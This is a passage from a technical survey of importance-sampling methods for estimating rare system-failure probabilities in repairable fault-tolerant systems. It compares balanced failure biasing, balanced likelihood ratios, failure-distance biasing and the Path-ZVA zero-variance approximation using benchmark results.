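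The precision of a derivative estimate from ordinary simulation depends on the component. Nakayama proved in *Asymptotics of Likelihood Ratio Derivative Estimators in Simulations* that the derivative estimate's relative error grows no faster than that of the estimate of γ if a failure of the component type can trigger a step on one of the most likely paths to failure, or if the type's failure rate has the lowest order in the system. To leading order, these are exactly the types with the largest sensitivities. The theorem includes technical assumptions that rule out cancellation. If failures do not spread between components, these assumptions amount to requiring that at least two types share the lowest order.

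Under the same assumptions, balanced failure biasing estimates the derivative of γ with respect to every component's failure rate with bounded relative error. Nakayama's system with two duplicated component types and one highly reliable single component shows the difference in relative error per cycle at ε = 0.001 and p = 0.5:

| Quantity | Ordinary simulation | Balanced failure biasing |
|---|---|---|
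| γ | 32 | 2.8 |
| Derivative for either duplicated type | 71 | 6.6 |
| Derivative for the single component | 2,000 | 1.4 |

The biased cycles that start with a failure of the single component are almost useless for estimating γ, but they are why the derivative in the last row is so easy to estimate.

Nakayama also tested the method on a version of the IBM computing system in which the disks of one cluster were ten times more reliable than the others. With a million simulated events, ordinary simulation gave 99% confidence intervals of ±26% for the mean time to failure, ±55% for its sensitivity to the failure rate of one type of processor, and ±570% for its sensitivity to the failure rate of the reliable disks. Balanced biasing reduced these to ±6%, ±13% and ±35%.

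Simple failure biasing has no such general guarantee. It can estimate a derivative with bounded relative error even when its relative error for γ is unbounded. *General conditions for bounded relative error in simulations* (1996) gives conditions for derivative estimators similar to those for γ.

### An exception for the mean time to failure

The derivative of the mean time to failure needs more care than the derivative of γ. Write N for the numerator E[min(T_F, T_0)], and let a prime denote the derivative with respect to the chosen failure rate. By the quotient rule,

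(N/γ)′ = (γN′ − Nγ′)/γ².

Ordinary simulation estimates N very well, but the same unbiased cycles can estimate N′ poorly. *On derivative estimation of the mean time to failure in simulations* (1998) shows that some derivatives of N have unbounded relative error under ordinary simulation, and that this can make the relative error for the derivative of the mean time to failure unbounded too.

In the A and B example, most of the information about how N depends on λ_B comes from cycles that start with a type-B failure, which are only a fraction 2ε of unbiased cycles. The relative error of N′ is about 0.7/√ε per cycle. At ε = 0.001 this is 22, while the relative error of N is only 0.0004. The noise matters little here because N′ contributes very little to the derivative of the mean time to failure. The noise can dominate for a component that rarely fails and has almost no effect on system failure,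 because the derivative itself is then very small.

Balanced failure biasing estimates N′ with bounded relative error, and under certain conditions the estimated derivative of the mean time to failure then also has bounded relative error. An analyst who needs that derivative should therefore use biased cycles to estimate N′ too, even though unbiased cycles are better for N.

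## When does balanced failure biasing perform badly?

Balanced failure biasing has trouble with two kinds of system. If a breakdown takes many failures, the relative error stays bounded, but the bound can be too large for any affordable run. If the system can circle among a few likely states without returning to state 0, the variance can be infinite. (Long missions cause trouble as well, for the reasons given in the last section.)

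Neither problem arises in the unbalanced IBM computing system described earlier, so it shows how the method can perform under good conditions. In Nicola and colleagues' version, each of the other three disks in a cluster holds a copy of a different third of each disk's data, so a cluster survives the loss of one disk but not two. When a processor fails, there is a 1% chance that it causes a processor in the other set to fail. Every unit can fail in two equally likely ways, one of which takes twice as long to repair as the other, and a single repairer picks the next job at random. The system can go down after only two failures, such as those of both controllers in a set.

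With 100,000 biased cycles and 100,000 unbiased ones, balanced failure biasing estimated the unavailability to within 3.8% at 90% confidence. The variance was 167 times smaller than under ordinary simulation. The total effort, which also accounts for computing time, was 415 times smaller, so a calculation that takes one minute with biasing would take about seven hours without it.

Balanced failure biasing can also do worse than ordinary simulation when both get the same computing time. Reijsbergen and colleagues ran each method for two minutes on a similar fault-tolerant database. Balanced biasing reduced the variance per cycle about 350-fold, but it completed only 27,396 cycles while ordinary simulation completed 32 million. Its 95% confidence interval was therefore wider, at ±14.9% against ±8.1%. They attribute this to the biasing parameter of 0.5, which makes cycles longer, but that can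 hardly be the whole explanation. At p = 0.5 the number of failed components behaves like a fair random walk, and in a system with a few dozen components a cycle should average some tens of jumps at most, compared with about two under ordinary simulation. A thousandfold slowdown suggests that the implementation was also inefficient.

### When a breakdown takes many failures

The earlier calculation for c equally reliable types of component with two units each extends to n units of each type, if the system goes down when all n units of any type have failed. After the first failure, the simulation now has to pick the same type n − 1 more times, each time with probability p/c, so

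(relative error)² ≈ (c/p)^(n−1) − 1.

Each additional failure required for a breakdown multiplies the number of cycles needed by about c/p, which is 20 with ten types and p = 0.5. The table shows how many cycles are needed for a 5% standard error if each unit fails at 0.001 times the total repair rate.

| Units of each type | Balanced failure biasing | Ordinary simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,600 | 400,000 |
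| 3 | 160,000 | 200 million |
| 4 | 3.2 million | 67 billion |
| 6 | 1.3 billion | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

At this failure rate, balanced biasing always needs far fewer cycles than ordinary simulation, but with six units of each type it still needs more than a billion. Raising p to 0.9 would reduce that to about 68 million.

An experiment by Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2012), in *Rare Event Simulation for Highly Dependable Systems with Fast Repairs*, supports the formula. Their distributed database has nine types of component and fails when n units of any type are down. Their confidence intervals for the unavailability imply a relative error per cycle of about 6 for n = 2 and 25 for n = 3. The ratio is 4.2, and the formula predicts √18 ≈ 4.2.

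For n = 6, balanced biasing ran about 800,000 cycles and gave an unavailability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, with a 95% interval extending up to 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁷. The paper's own method, which uses the likely paths to failure, gave 1.17 × 10⁻¹⁶ with an error of about 1%. Balanced biasing follows one of the nine direct paths only about once in 1.9 million cycles, so a run of this length will usually contain none of them.

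### When the components fail often

Balanced failure biasing can do worse than no biasing at all when a system has a lot of redundancy and its components are reliable but not highly reliable. Nicola and colleagues distinguish such systems, in which spares reduce the need for each unit to be reliable, from systems with highly reliable components and little redundancy. Balanced biasing gives each type of failure a probability of p/c. If the true probability is already about that large, the biasing does not make the path to a breakdown any more likely.

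Alexopoulos and Shultes (1998) tested a communications network of this kind in *The Balanced Likelihood Ratio Method for Estimating Performance Measures*. The network has ten nodes and 21 links. Each link has two identical components and works if at least one of them works. The system is down when nodes 1 and 10 cannot communicate. Each component fails on average once every 33 hours and takes two and a half hours to repair, and there are four repairers.

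The unavailability is only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, but individual failures are common. When one component is down, the other 41 fail at a total rate of 1.23 per hour, while the repair rate is 0.4 per hour. The next jump therefore has a 75% probability of being a failure, and biasing with p = 0.5 would make failures less frequent. Even when all four repairers are busy, the next jump still has about a 40% probability of being a failure.

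All 42 components of the network are working only about 4% of the time, and an ordinary cycle contains about 45 jumps, compared with two for most cycles in the computing system. The weight of a simulated cycle in the network is therefore a product of dozens of factors, some above 1 and some below, and it varies greatly between cycles. After ten million biased cycles, the 90% confidence interval was ±18.5%, compared with ±5.1% for ten million cycles of ordinary simulation. Allowing for computing time, ordinary simulation was about twelve times as efficient.

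Nicola and colleagues report that balanced biasing also estimated the unavailability less efficiently than ordinary simulation for a larger network, taken from a later paper by Alexopoulos and Shultes. The network has 20 nodes, five repairers and three kinds of link. Links of one kind have three components and fail when two are down. Links of the other two kinds have one or two components and fail as soon as any component does. Components fail on average once every 13 to 40 hours and take between half an hour and an hour to repair.

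### Repairs that cancel earlier failures

Alexopoulos and Shultes designed their balanced likelihood ratio method for such networks. Because a component must fail before it can be repaired, the method can set the probability of each repair to cancel the weight of an earlier failure.

In its basic form, for components whose failure rates have the same order of magnitude, the method works as follows.

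1. When a component fails, compute the factor ℓ = P(x,y)/Q(x,y) as usual, multiply it into the weight, and also put it on top of a stack.
2. In the next state, let ℓ be the factor now on top of the stack. Give each possible repair the probability Q(x,y) = ℓ × P(x,y), and give the failures everything that remains, which is 1 − ℓ(1 − f(x)) in total.
3. If a repair happens, its factor is P/Q = 1/ℓ. It cancels the stored factor exactly, and the program removes ℓ from the stack.

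The method therefore has no fixed biasing parameter. The total probability of failure depends on the cycle's history and rises towards 1 as ℓ decreases. Components whose failure rates differ by an order of magnitude or more have separate stacks.

If the failures keep their natural proportions, none of their factors can exceed 1. This is because ℓ is at most 1, so the failures' total probability is never lower than its true value f(x). At any moment the weight of the cycle is the product of the factors still on the stacks, so it never exceeds 1 either. It follows that

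E_Q[(I L)²] ≤ E_Q[I L] = γ,

and the variance is at most γ − γ², which is the variance of ordinary simulation. Measured per cycle, the method can never do worse than no biasing. Balanced failure biasing offers no such protection.

The system with three identical components from the section on balanced biasing shows the cancellation at work. With one component down, the next jump is a failure with probability δ₁ = 0.091, and with two down, with probability δ₂ = 0.048. A repair from the state with one component down would end the cycle with a result of zero, so the simulation can safely force a second failure there, which has the factor δ₁. With two components down, the repair then gets probability δ₁(1 − δ₂) and the failure gets 1 − δ₁(1 − δ₂). A repair has the factor 1/δ₁, and the forced failure that follows it has the factor δ₁ again, so going back and forth between the two states leaves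 the weight unchanged. Every cycle ends in system failure with the same weight,

δ₁δ₂ / (1 − δ₁(1 − δ₂)) ≈ 0.0047,

which is γ itself. The variance is zero, whereas balanced failure biasing with p = 0.5 had a relative error of 1.6 on this system. Larger systems do not work out so neatly, but the loops of failure and repair still cancel.

A weight of at most 1 does not guarantee bounded relative error, since the weight in ordinary simulation is always 1 and the relative error still grows without limit. Alexopoulos and Shultes state that their method has bounded relative error in balanced systems if the failures keep their natural proportions. In unbalanced systems, its relative error is bounded if the shares do not depend on the failure rates, for example if each link's share is proportional to its number of working components.

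They also tried two refinements. One gives more probability to failures on a minimum cut, a smallest set of links whose loss would disconnect the two nodes. The other starts a new cycle whenever exactly three components are down, because the network so rarely has all its components working. An ordinary simulation supplies the starting states, so that they have the right distribution, and a biased cycle runs from each. These cycles are not independent, so the confidence interval has to be computed from the averages of large batches.

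The results on the ten-node network were as follows. The last column compares efficiency, including computing time, with ordinary simulation.

| Method | Biased cycles | 90% interval | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | none | ±5.1% | 1 |
| Balanced failure biasing | 10 million | ±18.5% | 0.08 |
| Balanced likelihood ratios | 1 million | ±3.1% | 3.8 |
| The same, with minimum cuts | 1 million | ±2.4% | 2.7 |
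| The same, with cuts and cycles from three failures | 1 million | ±1.4% | 32 |

The computing time spent tracking the minimum cuts outweighed the gain in precision. Only the shorter cycles made the tracking worthwhile.

Alexopoulos and Shultes then varied all the failure rates together. A reduction of 9% was enough to make balanced failure biasing more efficient than ordinary simulation, but its advantage levelled off at a factor of about five, even when the rates were nearly halved. Over the same range, the advantage of the last method in the table grew from a factor of 32 to about 2,800. The theorem on bounded relative error implies that the advantage of balanced biasing must eventually grow without limit too, but these failure rates were not low enough to show it. The measured efficiencies were also erratic. When the rates were 21%, 10% and 0% above the original values, the efficiency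 of balanced biasing was 0.039, 0.00075 and 0.083. Such jumps are typical of sample variances that depend on a few huge weights.

On the 20-node network, Nicola and colleagues conclude that balanced failure biasing is not at all effective and that balanced likelihood ratios seem to help, with or without minimum cuts. In a version of the network with much lower unavailability, the method with minimum cuts was orders of magnitude more efficient than balanced failure biasing, and ordinary simulation produced no system failures.

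The ranking was different for the computing system, where balanced failure biasing did better than balanced likelihood ratios on the unbalanced version and about equally well on the balanced one. With minimum cuts, balanced likelihood ratios did appreciably better than balanced failure biasing for the mean time to failure of both versions and for the unavailability of the balanced version. The advantage of balanced likelihood ratios thus depends on the kind of system. In *Adapted Importance Sampling Schemes for the Simulation of Dependability Models*, Carrasco describes the method as seemingly more efficient than balanced failure biasing when redundancy is high and failure rates are not much smaller than repair rates.

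### Loops that the simulation leaves too soon

The proof that balanced failure biasing has bounded relative error assumes that some repair is possible whenever a component is down. Many real maintenance policies violate this assumption. Under deferred repair, the operator waits until several components have failed before sending a repairer, for example because a trip to a remote site for a single component may cost too much. Under group repair, the crew then returns all the failed components to service at once.

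Carrasco proves that balanced failure biasing still has bounded relative error with deferred repair if repair starts when the set of failed components meets some condition and then continues until everything works. Before repair starts, failures can only accumulate, and once it has started, every further failure competes with a repair. The system therefore cannot return to an earlier state without passing through state 0 or making a rare jump.

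Balanced failure biasing can perform badly under policies that let repairs stop earlier, for example if each component type has its own crew and threshold. A failed unit of one type may then wait while units of another type repeatedly fail and return to service. This is a high-probability cycle, a loop away from state 0 whose probability does not vanish as ε goes to 0. Juneja and Shahabuddin (2001), in *Fast Simulation of Markov Chains with Small Transition Probabilities*, showed that models of many common systems contain such loops, and that the existing importance sampling schemes could have infinite variance on these models.

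The variance becomes infinite in the same way as when p is too close to 1. If a loop has true probability π and simulated probability q, each circuit multiplies a path's term in the second moment by π²/q, so the variance is finite only if π² < q. Ordinary loops of one failure and one repair satisfy this easily because π is at most of order ε. For a high-probability cycle, π does not shrink as failures become rarer, so the simulation has to follow the loop often enough to keep q above π².

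Reijsbergen and colleagues tested balanced biasing on a small model with such a loop. The system has five components of type 1 and two of type 2, and it fails when all components of either type are down. One component of each type is active and the others are spares that cannot fail. The active type-2 component fails at rate ε and the active type-1 component at rate ε/50. The type-2 repair unit starts at once and works at rate 1. The type-1 repair unit starts only when two components are down and then repairs all of them together.

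In state (a, b), a components of type 1 and b components of type 2 have failed. No repair is possible in state (1,0). The next jump is a type-2 failure with probability 50/51, and for small ε the repair of that component almost certainly follows. The loop (1,0) → (1,1) → (1,0) therefore has true probability π ≈ 0.98. After entering (1,0), the chain goes round this loop 50 times on average before a second type-1 failure starts the group repair.

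The most likely paths to failure fall into two groups:

- **No type-1 failure.** The path (0,0) → (0,1) → (0,2) has probability 0.98ε.
- **One type-1 failure.** The chain enters (1,0), circles any number of times and then goes from (1,1) to (1,2). Any one of these paths has a probability below 0.02ε, but together they also add up to 0.98ε.

So γ ≈ 1.96ε, and half of it comes from paths with dozens of circuits. Balanced failure biasing with p = 0.5 gives the type-2 failure in (1,0) probability 1/2 and the repair in (1,1) probability 1/2, so q = 1/4. Then π²/q is about 3.8 and the variance is infinite. Changing p doesn't help, because the equal split in (1,0) keeps q below 1/2 and π² is 0.96, so π²/q is always above 1.

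At ε = 10⁻⁵ the true value is 1.96 × 10⁻⁵. With 10,000 runs, balanced failure biasing gave 1.18 × 10⁻⁵ ± 19.7%, so the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, below the true value. At ε = 10⁻⁷ the reported interval was narrower, ±7%, but the estimate was 42% too low.

The simulation produces a failing path with k circuits with probability 4⁻ᵏ/16, so an experiment of 10,000 runs will typically include such paths only up to four or five circuits. It thus finds all of the first group's probability but only about a tenth of the second's, and its estimate of about 1.1ε is too low. About one experiment in 1,700 would contain a failing path with ten circuits, and that path alone would raise the estimate to about fourteen times the true value.

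Balanced biasing also did poorly with deferred repair in the 2012 experiments. These estimated the probability that a version of the distributed database with seven component types would fail within 840 hours, where repair of each type began after two failures. In the same computing time, balanced biasing achieved ±9.6% and ordinary simulation ±5.4%. The length of the mission probably contributed to this result, and the failure probability, 9.4 × 10⁻⁴, was not especially small.

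### Biasing less after a likely jump

Juneja and Shahabuddin concluded that a scheme must assign probabilities so that the variance built up over repeated cycles stays bounded. They developed two methods that have bounded relative error for systems with high-probability cycles.

Reijsbergen and colleagues describe and test a version that uses only the previous jump, so it does not need to find the loops beforehand. If that jump was rare (its probability vanishes with ε), the scheme gives the rare jumps from the current state a total probability of p, as balanced biasing does. If the previous jump was likely, it gives them a small total probability δ, set to 1/100 in the experiments. A chain that is circling among likely states therefore mostly continues to do so.

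In the deferred-repair model, the jump from (1,0) to (1,1) is a likely one, so the repair in (1,1) now has probability 1 − δ instead of 1/2. If the jumps from (1,0) also keep their natural proportions, the loop has simulated probability q = π(1 − δ), and

π²/q = π/(1 − δ).

This is below 1 if δ is less than 1 − π, or about 0.02, so δ = 0.01 is small enough. (The formula printed in the *Path-ZVA* paper splits the jumps from (1,0) equally, which would leave the variance infinite, but the reported estimates fit natural proportions much better.)

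The modified scheme corrected the underestimation. At all four values of ε, from 0.1 down to 10⁻⁷, its 95% interval contained the true value. At ε = 10⁻⁵ the estimate was 1.72 × 10⁻⁵ ± 23.9%. The intervals were wide because the first failure of a cycle is a likely jump, so the scheme also lowers the probability of the second failure on the direct path (0,0) → (0,1) → (0,2). That path appears only a few dozen times in 10,000 runs, compared with about 1,250 times under balanced biasing. A larger δ would produce it more often, but a value above 0.02 would make the variance infinite again. Choosing δ therefore requires knowing roughly how likely the chain is to leave the loop.

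No fixed δ is small enough if the probability of leaving the loop tends to zero. Reijsbergen and colleagues built such a case by changing the model so that type 2 has three components, and the first type-1 failure occurs at rate ε but later ones at rate ε². From (1,0), the chain then starts the group repair with a probability of only about ε per circuit, so it goes round the loop about 1/ε times. The probability of completing three type-2 failures during any one circuit is about ε². Over 1/ε circuits, these probabilities add up to about ε. Half of all cycles enter (1,0), so γ is about ε/2.

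The estimates from 10,000 runs, with 95% intervals, were as follows.

| ε | True γ | Balanced failure biasing | Modified scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6 × 10⁻² | 2.7 × 10⁻² ± 46% | 9.4 × 10⁻² ± 128% |
| 0.01 | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ ± 47% | 6.1 × 10⁻³ ± 62% |
| 0.001 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ ± 57% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ ± 29% |
| 0.0001 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ ± 100% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ ± 41% |
| 0.00001 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ± 58% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ ± 80% |

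In the last row, the modified scheme's estimate is too low by a factor of about 140 and the balanced biasing estimate by a factor of about 12,000. The balanced estimates fall roughly in proportion to ε² instead of ε, because the simulated paths include only a few circuits of the loop. Under the modified scheme with δ = 0.01, a simulated path goes round the loop about 100 times before a rare jump takes it out. That is enough at ε = 0.01 but far too few at ε = 0.00001, when a real cycle that enters the loop goes round about 100,000 times.

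The scheme fails where the condition on δ is not met. The rare jumps from both states of the loop make 1 − π about 2ε, so δ = 0.01 is small enough at ε = 0.01 but not at ε = 0.001, and from that row on the intervals do not contain the true value. This is consistent with the theorem of Juneja and Shahabuddin, which assumes a path of significant probability from every state back to the state where cycles begin. The changed model has no such path from (1,0) to state 0.

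Making δ smaller than 2ε would satisfy the condition, but each run that entered the loop would then take on the order of 1/ε jumps. Reijsbergen and colleagues left ordinary simulation out of this comparison because its runs also took too long. Before the simulation starts, their own method, Path-ZVA, replaces the loop with direct jumps to the states that can follow it. It remained accurate on both versions of the model.

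## Can the distance to failure guide the biasing better?

Balanced failure biasing gives every possible failure the same chance, whether or not it brings the system closer to system failure. If the distance from each state to system failure is known, the simulation can favour the failures that reduce that distance.

In the earlier system with c equally reliable component types and n units of each, those are further failures of the type that failed first, and balanced biasing gives them only 1/c of the failure probability.

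### Counting the failures that remain

In *Failure distance-based simulation of repairable fault-tolerant systems* (1992), Carrasco added failure distance to failure biasing. The failure distance of a state is the smallest number of further component failures that would bring the system down. Carrasco reports speedups of orders of magnitude over failure biasing in typical cases.

The distance comes from the system's minimal cuts. A minimal cut is a set of components whose joint failure brings the system down, and no smaller part of the set would be enough. The running example has two minimal cuts, the four type-A components and the two type-B components. To find the distance of a state, the program counts the components still working in each cut and takes the smallest count. In state (1,0) the counts are three and two, so the distance is two.

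Carrasco later refined the method to measure the distance to system failure in failure transitions instead of components, because a single transition can make several components fail at once. A failure transition is dominant if it reduces this distance by one. As before, failures get a total probability of p when repair is also possible. A fraction θ of the failure probability goes to the dominant transitions, and the other failure transitions share the rest. The balanced version of the scheme divides each portion equally among its transitions.

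In the system with c types, the only dominant transition after the first failure is another failure of the same type, so its probability rises from p/c to pθ. For small ε this gives

(relative error)² ≈ 1/(pθ)^(n−1) − 1,

which no longer depends on the number of types. With six units of each type and p = θ = 0.8, a 5% standard error takes about 3,300 cycles. Balanced failure biasing with the same p and ten types takes about 122 million.

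The running example shows a weakness of counting failures without regard to their probabilities. In state (0,0), two type-B failures are the shortest way to a breakdown, so a type-B failure is dominant and a type-A failure is not. The type-A path contributes 43% of γ, but with p = θ = 0.8 the scheme follows it in only 0.8% of cycles. The relative error is then 4.7, compared with 2.5 for balanced failure biasing at p = 0.8. If θ is 1/2, the two schemes coincide on this system, and no other value of θ does noticeably better. This is consistent with the theory, since Carrasco guarantees an improvement over balanced failure biasing only for balanced systems, and the evidence for the scheme on unbalanced ones is experimental.

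Finding the cuts can also take a lot of computation. A system of twenty different components that fails when any ten are down has 184,756 minimal cuts. Suñé and Carrasco (2000), in *A Failure-Distance Based Method to Bound the Reliability*, note that computing all the minimal cuts of a system is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They instead compute lower bounds on the distance from the fault tree, a diagram of AND and OR gates that shows which combinations of failures bring the system down. The distance for an OR gate is the smallest of its inputs' distances, and the distance for an AND gate whose inputs have no components in common is the sum of theirs.

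Suñé and Carrasco used these bounds for numerical calculation, but a simulation could use them too. A wrong distance would make the biasing less efficient, but the estimate would remain unbiased as long as every transition kept a positive probability.

### The zero-variance simulation, one jump at a time

The ideal guide is the probability of failure itself. Let μ(x) be the probability that the system, now in state x, fails before it returns to state 0. It is 1 in a failed state and 0 once the chain has returned to state 0. For a cycle that is just starting, it is γ. In every other state it is an average over the possible next states:

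μ(x) = Σ P(x,y) μ(y), summed over y.

The zero-variance simulation multiplies each transition probability by the failure probability of the next state, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

Q(x,y) = P(x,y) μ(y)/μ(x).

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability of moving from x to y given that the system will fail before the cycle ends. Each jump multiplies the weight by P/Q = μ(x)/μ(y), so along a failing path x₀, x₁, …, x_n the weight is

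[μ(x₀)/μ(x₁)] × [μ(x₁)/μ(x₂)] × … × [μ(x_{n−1})/μ(x_n)] = μ(x₀)/μ(x_n) = γ.

The intermediate terms cancel. A return to state 0 has probability zero, so every cycle ends in system failure and contributes exactly γ. Balanced likelihood ratios happened to reproduce this measure on the system with three identical components.

For a larger system the measure is out of reach, because μ is the solution of the linear equations that were too numerous to solve in the first place. But the formula still works with an approximation v in place of μ:

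Q(x,y) = P(x,y) v(y) / Σ P(x,z) v(z), with the sum over z.

The estimator remains unbiased if v is positive wherever μ is. Multiplying v by the same constant in every state does not change the estimator, so v only needs to match the relative sizes of the failure probabilities.

L'Ecuyer and Tuffin proved that the relative error is bounded if v has the same order as μ in every state. This condition is met if v(x) is the probability of the most likely path from x to failure. They also proved that if v/μ tends to 1 in every state as ε tends to zero, the relative error tends to zero too, a property known as vanishing relative error. This stronger condition is met if v(x) is the sum of the probabilities of all lowest-order paths from x to failure.

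In the running example, the values for the states on the two most likely paths are as follows.

| State | μ, to leading order | Order of μ |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 6ε³ | 3 |
| (2,0) | 2ε² | 2 |
| (3,0) | ε | 1 |
| (0,1) | 4ε² | 2 |

From state (0,0), a type-A failure has probability close to 1 and leads to a state with μ ≈ 6ε³. A type-B failure has probability 2ε and leads to a state with μ ≈ 4ε². Multiplying each probability by its μ gives 6ε³ and 8ε³, so the simulation starts with type A with probability 3/7 and type B with probability 4/7. These are the true proportions of first failures among the paths that end in system failure.

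A cruder choice keeps only the order of v in ε, setting v to ε³ in (1,0) and ε² in (0,1). The probabilities for the first jump are then 1/3 and 2/3. In either case, the chain then goes almost directly to failure, and the relative error is about 0.20 at every small ε. A 5% standard error takes about 16 cycles, compared with 10,000 for balanced failure biasing at p = 0.5.

### L'Ecuyer and Tuffin's approximation

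L'Ecuyer and Tuffin find the most likely path from a state to a failed state by giving each transition the length −log P and searching for the shortest path. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest path is the most probable one. They call the resulting approximation v₀. It tends to be accurate close to failure, but it leaves out more alternative paths further away, so it can be much too low near state 0.

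They correct for this with a short preliminary simulation that gives a rough estimate of γ. One version, v₁, raises v₀ to a power α, chosen so that v₁(0) equals that estimate. In the other, v₂, the exponent changes gradually from 1 near failure to α in state 0, so that v₂ stays close to v₀ where v₀ is already good.

Their main test system has three component types with n units of each, failing at rates ε, 1.5ε and 2ε². The system goes down when fewer than two units of some type are working. For this system, v₀ is the sum of the probabilities of three direct paths, one for each type. The variances from about a million runs of each method give the following relative errors per cycle.

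| n | ε | γ | Balanced failure biasing | v₀ | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 44 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 470 | 210 | 280 | 65 |
| 12 | 0.001 | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸ | no usable estimate | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

In the last row, where balanced failure biasing missed γ by twelve orders of magnitude, even v₀ gives the right value, with a relative error below 1. The third row is much harder because the components fail a hundred times more often. Many indirect paths then contribute to γ, and an approximation built from three direct paths is a poor guide.

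The benefit of the corrections is less clear than it appears from the table. With the stated rates, the three direct paths account for almost all of γ when ε is small, but the printed v₀(0) is too low by a factor of n − 1. So α seems to be correcting in part for an error in the calculation of v₀(0).

On the computer system from Shahabuddin's paper, balanced failure biasing has a relative error of 4.3 per cycle. All three approximations reduce it to between 0.02 and 0.03, so a single cycle estimates γ to within a few per cent.

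### How Path-ZVA works

In their test, L'Ecuyer and Tuffin used the structure of the system to pick out the direct paths. Reijsbergen and colleagues' Path-ZVA (zero-variance approximation) method finds the most likely paths automatically for any Markov chain whose transition probabilities have orders.

1. **Assign the orders.** The analyst chooses ε, and the program gives a transition order k if its probability lies between ε^(k+1) and ε^k.
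2. **Search forward from the initial state.** The length of a transition is its order. A variant of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm explores the nearest states first and stops when it has covered every state that is no further away than system failure itself. These states form the set Λ. The program also records the border states, which lie outside Λ but which the chain can enter directly from it.
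3. **Remove high-probability cycles.** If the search finds a loop of transitions of order 0, the program solves a small set of linear equations for the probabilities of leaving the loop by each exit. It then replaces the loop with direct jumps to those exits.
4. **Search backward from failure.** This gives each state in Λ its distance to failure, d(x), and, if wanted, the total probability of all paths of that order. The program treats border states as though they led to failure with probability 1.
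5. **Simulate.** Inside Λ the program uses the zero-variance formula, with v(x) equal either to ε^d(x) or to the total path probability. If the chain leaves Λ, the program goes back to the true probabilities for the rest of the cycle.

The last step works because a path that leaves Λ already has a higher order than γ, so it needs no further biasing.

The third step applies to the deferred-repair model from the last section, in which the chain circled between (1,0) and (1,1). At ε = 0.01, the program replaces the loop with jumps from (1,0) to (2,0) with probability of about 66%, to the failed state (1,2) with probability 33%, and to (2,1) with probability 0.6%. The simulation no longer goes round the loop, so the weight accumulates nothing there. However, the simulation also omits the time that the real system spends circling, so an analyst who wants the unavailability has to account for that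 time separately.

A poor choice of ε matters more here than in balanced failure biasing, because the orders now determine the simulated probabilities. If every transition has order 0, the program treats the whole model as one loop and tries to solve it numerically. If ε is just below 1, small differences in probability become large differences in order, so the simulation concentrates on the single most likely path and neglects others that are nearly as likely. Reijsbergen and colleagues suggest order 0 for repairs and 1 for ordinary failures, with higher orders for failures that are much rarer. They leave the best choice of ε to further research.

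The search is cheap only if Λ is small. In most of their models it is tiny compared with the full state space:

| Model | All states | States in Λ | Border states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed database, separate repair units | 421,875 | 48 | 84 |
| The same, first come, first served | 2.1 billion | 84 | 504 |
| Fault-tolerant database | 14.8 billion | 87 | 1,060 |
| Fault-tolerant control system | 1.9 trillion | 116 | 2,928 |

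The saving is smaller than it appears from the full counts, because γ can be calculated without distinguishing between failed states. After Reijsbergen and colleagues merged the failed states, the first database had 514 states and the fault-tolerant database had 59,051, few enough for a numerical solver to handle. The other two models still had more than 500,000. For highly redundant ten-node networks of the type Alexopoulos and Shultes studied, even Λ is very large.

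### What Path-ZVA guarantees

With v(x) = ε^d(x), Path-ZVA has bounded relative error. Each jump from x to y multiplies the weight by a factor of order d(x) − d(y). When these orders are added along a path, the intermediate distances cancel, as the values of μ did, so every failing path ends with a weight of order r. If a path has original order a and sampled order b, as before, then b = a − r, which satisfies the conditions for all moments of the estimator.

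If v(x) is the total probability of the lowest-order paths, the squared relative error falls to zero at least in proportion to ε, so rarer failures need fewer simulated cycles. The theorems of Reijsbergen and colleagues require Λ and its border to be finite, but the state space beyond them can be infinite, and the system can have high-probability cycles.

On the deferred-repair model, using path probabilities gives a much more precise estimate than using distances alone. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 runs, path probabilities gave 1.960 × 10⁻⁵ with a 95% interval of ±0.00%, while distances alone gave an interval of ±6.8%. States (1,0) and (0,1) are both at distance 1 from failure, but the failure probability is about 50ε from (1,0) and ε from (0,1). With distances alone, the simulation enters (1,0) in only one run out of 51, although half of γ comes from paths through that state. The resulting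 relative error of 3.5 per run stays the same however small ε becomes.

Vanishing relative error can lead to a reported confidence interval of zero width. When ε is very small, a run of 10,000 cycles may contain only the most likely paths, all with practically the same weight. The theorem on bounded normal approximation does not cover this case. The zero width does little harm, because the missing paths' share of γ is of order ε.

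The search has already computed the probability of the most likely paths, so the simulation only has to estimate the rest. Reijsbergen and colleagues tried adding this estimate to the known probability. For the deferred-repair model at ε = 0.01, this narrowed the interval from ±0.0060% to ±0.0001%. The method requires a second run of the search to find how often the simulation follows the most likely paths. Without correcting for that frequency, the interval widened to ±0.12%.

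The guarantees are weaker in practice for highly redundant systems, as they were for balanced failure biasing. One reason is the size of Λ. Another is that such systems have many paths whose order is only slightly higher than r, and at realistic failure rates these paths can together be more probable than the supposedly most likely ones.

### Results on the benchmarks

The simplest test has two component types with four units each, one active and three spare. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the 95% confidence interval was ±1.54% for balanced failure biasing and ±0.00% for Path-ZVA. The paper gives the sample size as 10,000 runs, but it must have been a million, because ordinary simulation at ε = 0.1 estimated γ as 1.038 × 10⁻³, which would be 10.38 failures in 10,000 runs, not a whole number.

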